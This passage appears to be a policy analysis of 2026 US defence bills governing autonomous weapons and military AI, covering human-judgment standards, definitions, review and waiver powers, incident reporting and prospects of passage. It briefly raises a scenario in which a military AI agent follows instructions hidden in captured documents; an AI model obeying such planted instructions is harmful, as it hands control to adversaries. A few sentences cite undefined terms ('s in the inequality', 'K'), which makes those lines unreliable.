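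The Coons–Reed bill divides Directive 3000.09's standard of human judgment into two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and level 2 covers the rest. The levels sort weapons by danger but don't specify how long a person must look at a target or what they must check. An officer with 18 seconds per target might still meet the standard. The committee's draft adds some useful detail, including ways for people to intervene, a fail-safe for manual control and records of the data and logic behind target selection.

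How much the law covers will also depend on its definitions. Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" targets without further human action. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) uses the phrase "identify, select, or engage" instead. An armed drone that finds a tank by itself and waits for a pilot to fire could fall under Schiff's definition but not Gillibrand's. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) defines the use of force as kinetic force against a target, which would probably leave out an agent that shuts down a power station by hacking it.

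#### Who reviews, and who can waive

The Coons–Reed bill would have Emil Michael, who is also responsible for speeding up deployment, review systems before development and again before fielding. The existing directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon at each stage, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The bill would require Michael only to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. It could therefore give the review a stronger legal basis but make it less independent.

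Michael could also waive an updated legal review for longer than a year if the department needs the system for a conflict or for a "compelling national interest". An updated review matters most when conditions are changing, as they do most in a war. The argument for a waiver is that lawyers may not finish in time to protect troops from a new weapon. A waiver that Michael had to justify again every 60 days would meet that need with less risk.

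The bill has a more careful exception for weapons that no person continuously monitors. The defence secretary must first find that such a weapon is safer and more reliable than approved alternatives under constant human supervision. He must then notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days, and any of them can block the exception by objecting. This would let the rule change as machines improve, while changing Anthropic's contract would require a new negotiation. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't overturn an executive decision without passing a law, so a court might strike out the committees' veto and leave the exception in place.

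#### The objection that law is too slow

Michael has argued that the rules on autonomous weapons should change more often than they have. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon wanted to raise funding for its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. She asked whether the directive was keeping pace, and Michael replied that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that might have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch.

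No committee can foresee every such weapon, so a detailed statute may forbid something useful or miss something dangerous. But a strict rule for weapons that kill people need not cover Michael's interceptor, which would shoot at a missile. The bill already exempts some supervised defences against attacks on equipment. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law could expire after one or two years, so that Congress would have to revisit it. That would keep the rules current, but the protections would lapse if Congress couldn't agree on a new law.

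The House took a looser approach. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its version gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires procedures that identify which commanders authorise, supervise and end an autonomous system's use of force. This raises s in the inequality, because a named commander bears more of the loss. But a junior officer could take the blame for software that someone else chose, tested badly and told him to trust.

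#### Making breaches easier to see

Congress has already tried to make the Pentagon's exceptions more visible. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and must explain the reason for the waiver and how long it is expected to last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress could also require a notice when a waiver runs longer than expected.

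The same act requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but "major" means a system with at least 500 users in a year. A powerful cyber model used by 40 specialists might never qualify. The threshold keeps the workload manageable, but the number of users is a poor measure of how much damage a system could do.

The Senate committee's draft would add a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House bill has a similar reporting programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. If one unit discovers that an agent follows instructions hidden in captured documents, others could disconnect theirs before an adversary finds out. But units may hide mistakes if they expect punishment, and a spy who gained access to the repository would have a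 list of weaknesses.

Testing also needs staff. The draft gives much of the work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two-thirds. Without more money, the office might check paperwork instead of running tests.

#### Provisions that would widen access

Both bills also encourage the department to use more AI. The Coons–Reed bill would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable. The House bill would speed up the approval of new models, and the Senate bill would set up a department-wide system for using AI agents, as MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports. Faster approval is compatible with firm limits if the tests are good, but it lowers K for every connection it covers.

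The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's full bill, also lists sections on competition in AI procurement and alternative models on the Pentagon's generative AI platform. More suppliers would protect the Pentagon from high prices and sudden withdrawals. They would also make it easier to avoid each supplier's usage limits, which is another reason to put the most important limits into law.

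#### Whether any of it will pass

In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, 75% agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, according to the group's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. But the alternative in the question was leaving the decision "entirely to AI systems", which hardly any official defends, so the result is little guide to what voters think of software that recommends a target to a hurried officer.

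The House passed its bill in July. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the Senate had not passed the committee's draft by mid-November because Democrats objected to the level of defence spending and to the war with Iran. Staff had been negotiating a compromise since September, and a vote was unlikely before December. The senior Democrat on the House committee was unsure whether Trump would sign it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that by 1 December lawmakers were also trying to add restrictions on chip exports to China.

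The limits on AI could therefore drop out of the final text for reasons that have little to do with AI. Democrats could reintroduce them in January, when they will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed them, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which would take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.
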